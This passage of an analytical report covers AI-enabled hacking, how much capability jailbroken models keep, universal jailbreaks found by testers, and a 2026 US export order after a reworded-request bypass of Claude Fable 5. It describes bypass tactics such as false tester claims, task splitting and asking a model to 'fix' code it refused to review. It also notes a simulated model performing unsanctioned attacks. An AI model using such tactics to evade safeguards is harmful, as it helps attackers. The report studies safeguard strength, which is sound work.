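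Like the study of the 832 accounts, the comparison includes only Claude users who were caught, so it may leave out the most sophisticated state hackers. Anthropic acknowledges that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

Microsoft's annual security report, published in October 2026, also found that AI was adding speed and scale to attacks rather than new methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026). The NCSC came to a similar view of that autumn's attacks. But Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), an Italian summary of Microsoft's report, reports that the most sophisticated intrusions still need significant human involvement and that fully autonomous attacks are not yet the norm. If so, a group with skilled people still has an advantage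 over one that has only the model.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and governments reported

Microsoft (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, says that agents are "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". This is more cautious than Anthropic's statement that AI carried out or orchestrated most of the operations it describes. The two accounts probably differ because Microsoft studies attacks of every kind, while Anthropic chose notable cases among people who were already using Claude.

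Microsoft and Anthropic largely agree about Russia. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) says that Russian groups use AI-generated tools to speed up and expand their operations. It reports more limited use by Chinese state groups, some of which use AI to search for flaws or get tips on exploiting them. GTG-10007 did the same kind of work on a much larger scale, but Anthropic has not shown that it was a state group, so the accounts do not conflict. North Korean groups used AI to invent personas for fake IT workers, write malware and manage infrastructure, and some experimented with agents. Microsoft expects Russia, China, North Korea and Iran to use more autonomous systems.

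Microsoft's figures on how attackers get in are harder to interpret. Of the intrusions its responders investigated, 23% began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AI-written messages are probably part of the reason. However, the share that began with social engineering, which Microsoft evidently counts separately, fell from 15% to 7%. Together, the two rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than the rise in phishing alone. The figures cover both criminals and states, and do not show which attackers used AI.

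OpenAI's threat reports from June to October 2026 deal more with propaganda than with hacking. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that tried to influence American debates about technology. Some of the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients, and they disguised their location to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, covers similar Russian and Iranian campaigns.

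State hackers may still have been using ChatGPT, as OpenAI may have chosen to publish only its propaganda cases. OpenAI helped Microsoft investigate the hotel campaign, which suggests that it had relevant information. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had banned accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts. Their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups and fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence.

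Governments have added little to Anthropic's account of the two espionage operations. The American and British attribution of Midnight Blizzard supports part of the case about GTG-20006, but it does not cover the use of Claude. The US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies in the week that Anthropic published its report, but according to CyberScoop, the agencies accused the companies of copying American models, not of breaking into networks. Press coverage of GTG-10007 relies on Anthropic's account. A victim, or the maker of the security product in which the students found flaws, would be better placed to confirm it.

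## How much cyber capability survives a jailbreak

When Google and Anthropic explain how attackers got around safeguards, they mostly describe pretexts, task splitting and stolen access. A universal jailbreak could be more useful to an attacker than any of these, depending on how well the model still works afterwards. A model that has to work through an elaborate disguise to reach the real task may do that task badly, and the attacker might then do better with a weaker model that never refuses.

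### Measuring the loss

Researchers give a model the same hard tasks with and without the jailbreak and compare the scores. The relative loss is the share of the normal score that disappears:

relative loss = 1 − (score with the jailbreak ÷ score without it)

If a hypothetical model solves 70% of a set of tasks when unrestricted and 63% when jailbroken, it has lost one tenth of its ability (63/70 = 0.9), although its score fell by only seven percentage points.

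The score without the jailbreak has to come from a model that attempts the tasks. An ordinary model would refuse most dangerous tasks and score close to zero, so the jailbreak would seem to make the model more capable. Researchers therefore use harmless questions that need similar knowledge, or a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

A jailbreak can show little or no loss of capability in tests and still be useless to an attacker, because researchers can score answers that a classifier would have blocked in practice.

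### The jailbreak tax

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about answer quality to 2024, when Souly and colleagues found that many published jailbreaks got answers that looked compliant but were worse than the model's normal ones. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". They tested eight jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak.

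Developers could take some reassurance from the jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's performance after a jailbreak, since an attacker who got past the safeguards might still get poor help. But even in 2025 this reassurance was limited, because an attacker can choose a jailbreak that reduces performance only a little. The models were also fairly weak by later standards.

### The May 2026 study of Claude models

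Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the tax still applied to stronger models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, testing one at two levels of reasoning effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked live safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic examples. The tasks were five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

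The table averages the scores that Zhu and colleagues published for the five sets.

| Model | Score without jailbreak | Average score with jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

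The loss from a jailbreak shrinks as models get stronger. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost an average of only 3.5% on four of the five question sets. Its overall average loss was higher because its score on the fifth set, about laboratory cloning of DNA, fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

The relative loss probably understates how much ability the weakest model lost, because guessing alone scores about 25% on four-option questions. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions of this kind. If we subtract 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing, it lost nearly two thirds of its ability on that set. With the same correction, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 8%, so the gap between weak and strong models is larger than the table shows.

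The capability a jailbroken model retains matters more to an attacker than the amount it loses. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every set of questions. At ordinary effort, the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6 to slightly below Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. That four-month gap is close to the lag AISI measured in open-weight models on cyber tasks. If both comparisons held for the same tasks, an attacker with an average jailbreak would gain little over using a good open-weight model, but one with a better jailbreak would be clearly ahead.

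### The best jailbreak matters more than the average

Most of the 28 jailbreaks hardly ever got past Anthropic's current biology classifier, so the averages include many that an attacker could not have used. Several others got through at least half the time but reduced the models' ability by about a third.

On the three models that Anthropic protects with this classifier, one universal jailbreak got 92 to 100% of harmful biology requests through, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Zhu and colleagues used only 25 such requests, so 92% means 23 of them. The next best jailbreak got 84% through on two of the models, which lost 10 to 14% of their ability.

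The researchers found the best jailbreak with an automated technique that AISI had announced in February 2026. They found no tendency for versions that evaded the classifier better to degrade the model's answers more. Such a trade-off would have given defenders some protection.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. The conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which could more easily argue that its models are safe if jailbreaks did make them much less capable. However, the study covers only one company's models and no cyber tasks.

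### Do the results hold for hacking?

Losses may be larger in cyber operations. Zhu and colleagues found that performance generally fell more on questions requiring more reasoning than on questions of recall, though they call this pattern only suggestive because they had just five sets of questions. An intrusion also takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the next.

In a preliminary test, the researchers ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals as an agent on open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8 to 15% for the same model on single questions. The universal jailbreak that had done well on questions was much more damaging here. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its set-up, which interfered with the agent's instructions, and expect an attacker would adapt it.

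The 40% is also an average over jailbreaks with very different effects, which reduced the score by between 1.7% and 75.6%. The agents did not keep up the disguise throughout, so a real monitor would probably have flagged them. An attacker who had to avoid being flagged might lose more capability, while one who spent longer adapting the jailbreaks might lose less.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, contains a more direct measurement. OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in rapidly increasing effort and would get worse results, so OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which don't have to be replaced each time. It took the best one its automated search had found and tested it on CyberGym, a set of tasks based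 on known flaws in real software.

The jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to solve the tasks, some of which took hundreds of tool calls. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a relative loss of 0.7%. Nearly all the protection came from the safeguards that interrupted the work. With blocking on, the same jailbreak initially succeeded on only 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

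This result need not conflict with the 40% loss in the Anthropic study. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it had, and the best of Anthropic's nine also reduced the model's ability very little. The low figures are a better estimate of the loss a skilled attacker would face, because such an attacker would look for a jailbreak that preserves the model's ability. The high figures may be more relevant to someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet and can't judge how good it is.

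Zhu and colleagues found that the more text a jailbreak added to a request, the worse the answer generally was. A claim to be an authorised tester, like GTG-1002's, adds only a sentence or two, so it presumably made Claude hardly any worse at hacking.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Digital Watch, it got prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received or in the deployed system. The accounts of the problem are brief. It left OpenAI's claim to have improved the safeguards without outside confirmation, but it doesn't show that the updates failed.

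A perfect score on OpenAI's requests shows that the jailbreak was broad, but not how good the answers were. Neither account gives a score for the jailbroken model on hard tasks.

OpenAI reports that AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and that OpenAI tried to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks "appeared" to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking, and it publishes no scores for them. But its own figures of 83.0% and 83.6% make the claim easy to believe.

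This account comes from OpenAI, and AISI's list of posts had no separate report on these tests by late November. OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating its own safeguards' failures, so the basic finding is probably sound. It is less clear how many jailbreaks AISI found, or whether they became harder to find from one round to the next. If the first jailbreak took two hours to find and the last took two days, that would be good evidence the fixes were working.

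OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and four private firms tested the model for over a month. The company estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. However, its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

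If a universal jailbreak preserves nearly all of a model's ability, AISI's tests with safeguards switched off roughly indicate how much capability a successful jailbreaker could get. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was a capable hacking assistant, but it still failed on AISI's hardest simulated network every time.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI invested more in training Astra itself to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks in a test using a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to beat earlier GPT models. This choice of prompts partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's much lower score, so the gap probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data.

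The test also left out the classifiers, so it does not show how often a user of the finished product would succeed. An 8.5% failure rate still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight different prompts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a run of refused jailbreaks might draw attention to the account.

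OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer led to working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, and neither did systematic variations of established jailbreaks. But a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI was still testing the protections it had added against these.

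Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Under those criteria, a jailbreak must get the model to give help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measures how much of the model's ability remains. It is reasonable to treat a jailbreak as more severe if it leaves the model useful than if it produces nonsense. The firms' result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not say how many of those they found.

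The results are encouraging, but they don't come from a repeat of the GPT-5.6 test. The Astra card's section on jailbreak testing describes no round by AISI, whose experts had succeeded every time before. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) doesn't test the safeguards either, because AISI turned the cyber classifiers off to see what the model would do without being asked. AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra also measured ability with the safeguards disabled. According to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help. That may well be true, but it describes the safeguards' design and doesn't measure how well they withstand a skilled tester.

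### What the tests leave out

AISI's testers had far more help than an attacker would, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary user mostly sees only whether the request worked. Developers have good reason to give testers this help, because it lets them find more weaknesses in the time available.

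The tests also provide little evidence about account bans. OpenAI switched off some enforcement when it worked with AISI on biological safeguards, so that the testers could examine other parts of the system. Outside such tests, an account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits together can trigger a review, and OpenAI may then restrict or ban it. Someone developing a jailbreak by trial and error will probably fail many times first, and a review could catch that pattern. Attackers who pool accounts or steal keys can spread those attempts out, but they then have to keep finding new accounts.

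A jailbreak test usually ends when the model has given the prohibited answer or finished the task. GTG-1002 had to keep Claude working through a whole campaign, and that sustained activity eventually led to its detection. A group with a perfect jailbreak would leave much the same trail of scanning and stolen passwords. OpenAI says no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker and lists account signals, monitoring and enforcement among its other safeguards. Testing only the safeguards that respond in real time will make the whole system look weaker than it is.

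How much monitoring helps a victim depends on the speed of the attack. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so monitoring that takes days to expose an attacker would not have helped.

AISI's tests probably overstate what an average criminal could do alone, because most attackers are less skilled than AISI's experts. But once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can buy or copy it. The tests may also understate what a well-funded group could do, since a state-sponsored group can spend months looking for a jailbreak, much longer than AISI's testers needed.

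A fairer test would give equally skilled people ordinary accounts and no inside information, keep enforcement active, and count the hours they spent, the accounts banned and the tasks they completed before OpenAI stopped them. It would be slower, more expensive and less useful for finding weaknesses than the present tests, but it would come closer to measuring how much protection the safeguards provide.

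### Why a patched jailbreak is not a solved problem

OpenAI stopped its best GPT-5.6 jailbreak, reducing its success rate from 10% to zero. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, even after OpenAI had worked to fix the ones AISI had reported. The new jailbreaks for Astra support that expectation, since OpenAI found them after its earlier fixes were in place.

A developer can also fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Testers report the ones they find, but attackers have reason to keep theirs secret. The developer then has to detect the jailbreak in use, work out how it succeeds and block it without blocking too much else. OpenAI has a response team on call at all hours for new findings, which should shorten the delay, but an attacker may complete the first attacks before the fix is ready.

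The protection from patches does add up, however. In OpenAI's tests, no variation on an established jailbreak produced a working exploit with Astra. The fixes and Astra's new training therefore seem to have blocked families of jailbreaks, at least for now, and not only the exact ones that testers had reported. OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, but does not claim that it can eliminate them.

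By that standard, the best evidence of progress would be that the same experts, with the same access, needed more hours to find a jailbreak. The published time is six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often" within hours for GPT-5.6, with no comparable figure for Astra. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If that system recorded how long each jailbreak took to find, how broadly it worked, and how much capability the model retained, outsiders could tell whether each round of patches had made jailbreaks take longer to find.

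## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5

When AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models, OpenAI responded with patches. But in June 2026, an apparently much narrower bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict who could use the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone within hours. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The dispute that followed was about whether bypassing a safeguard is dangerous in itself or only if it gives an attacker something new.

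### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports this rerouting. Mythos 5 lacked these cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

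According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cyber screening uses a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to check all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

These safeguards would matter little if Opus 4.8 could do the same work as the model behind them. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, running Mythos 5 with its safeguards off:

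| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw without clues, at least well enough to crash the program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The models perform similarly when given a description of the flaw, and differ more when they have to find one unaided. The gap is by far the widest in writing exploits, although the Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences. An attacker would therefore gain much more from a bypass that made Fable 5 write exploits like those in the Firefox test than from one that made it point out known flaws.

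### What testers found before release

Anthropic ran a public contest in which people tried to jailbreak its new cyber safeguards. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts produced a jailbreak for a particular task. But the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 running with similar safeguards, and they could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

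An automated attacker that could rewind did a little better. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. The firm then got Opus 4.8, running with those safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

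AISI made the most progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model, and warned against comparing these times with those from its tests of other models.

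Whether AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic's launch post defines one as a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards, and AISI had not found such a method. A looser definition, which requires only that a jailbreak work broadly, might include AISI's first jailbreak. The launch post claimed only that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks "so far", and it acknowledged AISI's progress. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) dropped the qualification about long tasks, which left the claim defensible but made it sound stronger than the evidence.

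Anthropic expected its safeguard classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and said that some narrower jailbreaks were inevitable.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios does not name them or say whether they had findings of their own.

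The most detailed public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. According to her account on her company's website, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

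Anthropic's statement of 12 June gave much the same account, in which the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris mentions, since trying the attack is often the simplest way to check a repair. But a demonstration of an exploit is more worrying than a repair, and Anthropic's case would have been more convincing if the company had mentioned the exploit code at the start.

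On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat without giving details. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order, but it relies on Axios, so the earlier time is probably right. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

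### How an export control reached people inside the United States

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Bloomberg reported that his letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, in an account carried by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. According to Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, the order fell under the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on exporting civilian technology that could also have military or intelligence uses.

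Under those rules, technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French employee in its office, the government treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export". The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

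Such a rule is awkward to apply to an online model. Customers receive the model's answers, not the model itself, and many reach it through another company's software. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into a tool for its staff, Anthropic sees the bank's account but not the nationality of the person typing. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

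The order was also poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak. As written, it would have cut off a British hospital's security team while letting an American criminal keep using the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, which had no comparable cyber safeguards for Amazon's technique to bypass. The order makes more sense if officials objected to foreign access to the underlying model in any form, but in that case the bypass was only part of the reason.

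Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without creating a general rule. That would explain how the government could act within a day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, treats the episode as formal confirmation that the deemed-export rules cover models offered online. That claim is too strong, because a letter to one company, withdrawn after 18 days, does not settle how a court would read the rules.

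### What the government said and what it never published

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. The government has not published Amazon's report, any assessment of its own, or the evidence that persuaded it to act quickly. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and was inferring which report had prompted the order.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public explanation of the order in a post on X. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated,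 and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or paused access.

An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national-security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. It is hard to say where that bar is. Earlier in the year, AISI had scored GPT-5.5 about the same as Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, which divides exploit development into 16 measurable achievements, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and GPT-5.5 only 4.44. The government could reasonably single out Mythos 5 for its ability to write exploits, but less reasonably for its hacking ability in general.

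The most serious allegation, that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, has the least public support. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* repeats a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected this. Nobody has publicly explained why the government suspected it. Anthropic's September threat report, which found no malicious hacking involving Fable or Mythos models, is weak evidence against the allegation.

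Politics may also have influenced the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Kahn also cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had made matters worse, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Moussouris has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. The order came without reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any of this had.

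### Was the bypass dangerous?

Officials never fully explained their case, but a reasonable one is easy to make. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Two days after Anthropic released one, a respected company showed that Fable 5 would answer a request it had refused if the request was reworded. Nobody could establish in an afternoon whether the same method would work on more dangerous problems. A short pause while Anthropic found out would have harmed the company much less than the suspension did.

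Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, the flaws were simple, and other public models could find them. It also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if the standard applied to every company. That is probably true, because testers regularly find worse jailbreaks. However, the administration applied the standard only to Mythos-level models, so most of the industry had less to fear than Anthropic implied.

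AISI's results make the order harder to explain. AISI had got several steps of a malicious task past Fable 5's safeguards, which sounds much worse than repairing code. Anthropic published this on launch day, but the government does not appear to have acted on it. Perhaps officials took a warning from Amazon's chief executive more seriously than a paragraph in a 300-page document, or Amazon's report may contain something that neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has described.

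Security researchers objected on different grounds. Moussouris argued that Amazon's technique was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to fix flaws, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to rescind the order. They considered it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

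The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. Anthropic itself did not claim this. It says that Mythos 5 does this work more effectively than any other model, and the Firefox results support that. The signatories' claim about Amazon's technique is better supported than their claim about the model as a whole.

If finding simple flaws is harmless defensive work, Fable 5 had no obvious reason to refuse the original request. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the harmful ones. It calls these requests the safety margin, and says that Amazon's technique got around the block on requests in the margin but not the block on harmful ones.

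After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, including malware, exploit development, and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. Finding flaws that those models can also find belongs to a low-risk category, which the classifiers block only some of the time. This distinction is sensible but must be difficult to apply, because a request to fix some code doesn't show how hard its flaws are to find. A classifier would have to judge that from the code or the answer, and the right judgment would change whenever a rival released a better model.

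### Testing the reply that other models can do it too

The researchers circumvented Fable 5's safeguard, though in a very mild way. Fable 5 refused a plain request for a security review, but when they asked for repairs instead, it gave them the help it had just refused. They did not lie in making the second request.

There is strong evidence that other models could give equal help with the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic said in its first statement that other public models needed no bypass to discover the flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon saw the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested. This would be better evidence than Anthropic's own tests because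 Amazon raised the alarm, but the newsletter's account is second-hand.

All these comparisons use the flaws that Amazon chose, which were already known or planted, and apparently simple. They do not show what would have happened if somebody had asked Fable 5 to fix code containing a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. If Fable 5 had found and repaired the flaw, an attacker could have learned about it from the repair, and no other public model would have worked as well. Such flaws probably exist, since Mythos 5 was clearly better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws without clues.

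Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability. This seems true of what Amazon demonstrated, but the technique might still be able to expose one. Anthropic could test this by making the same request about much harder code, with the original safeguards in place, and publishing how often Fable 5 found flaws that the other models missed.

The help is not known to have changed the outcome of any attack. Amazon's researchers did not break into any systems, and nobody has publicly identified a victim of the technique. On the three questions, the case does not show that any attack depended on circumvention. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model can't wait for a victim. The most useful question for its decision is whether the bypass gives attackers anything they can't get elsewhere, and this should be tested on the hardest tasks available.

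Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would presumably rate 0, although it was simple to use and not hard to think of.

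The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. Anthropic published the scale after a dispute in which the scale would have helped its case, so someone outside the company should check the comparisons with other models. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic responded similarly when another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information.

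### What Anthropic changed before the order was lifted

The government let the less restricted model return first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations that, according to GovConWire, operate and defend critical infrastructure. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes Lutnick as writing that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The sequence suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the model as about the bypass.

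The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. McCann attributes this figure to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards that strong, it is unclear why the government needed an order to strengthen them.

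The new classifier may also protect less than the figure suggests. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers also gave their plain request to an Opus model, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. So someone who repeated Amazon's experiment today might get much the same answer from the weaker model. The classifier provides protection only where Fable 5 would find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

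The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix for the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. She was right that it would weaken the model for them, but "only" is too strong if the classifier also stops Fable 5 from revealing harder flaws.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and neither side has published an agreement, so it is unclear which promises were conditions for lifting the order. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration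 at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### Has the government used the power again?

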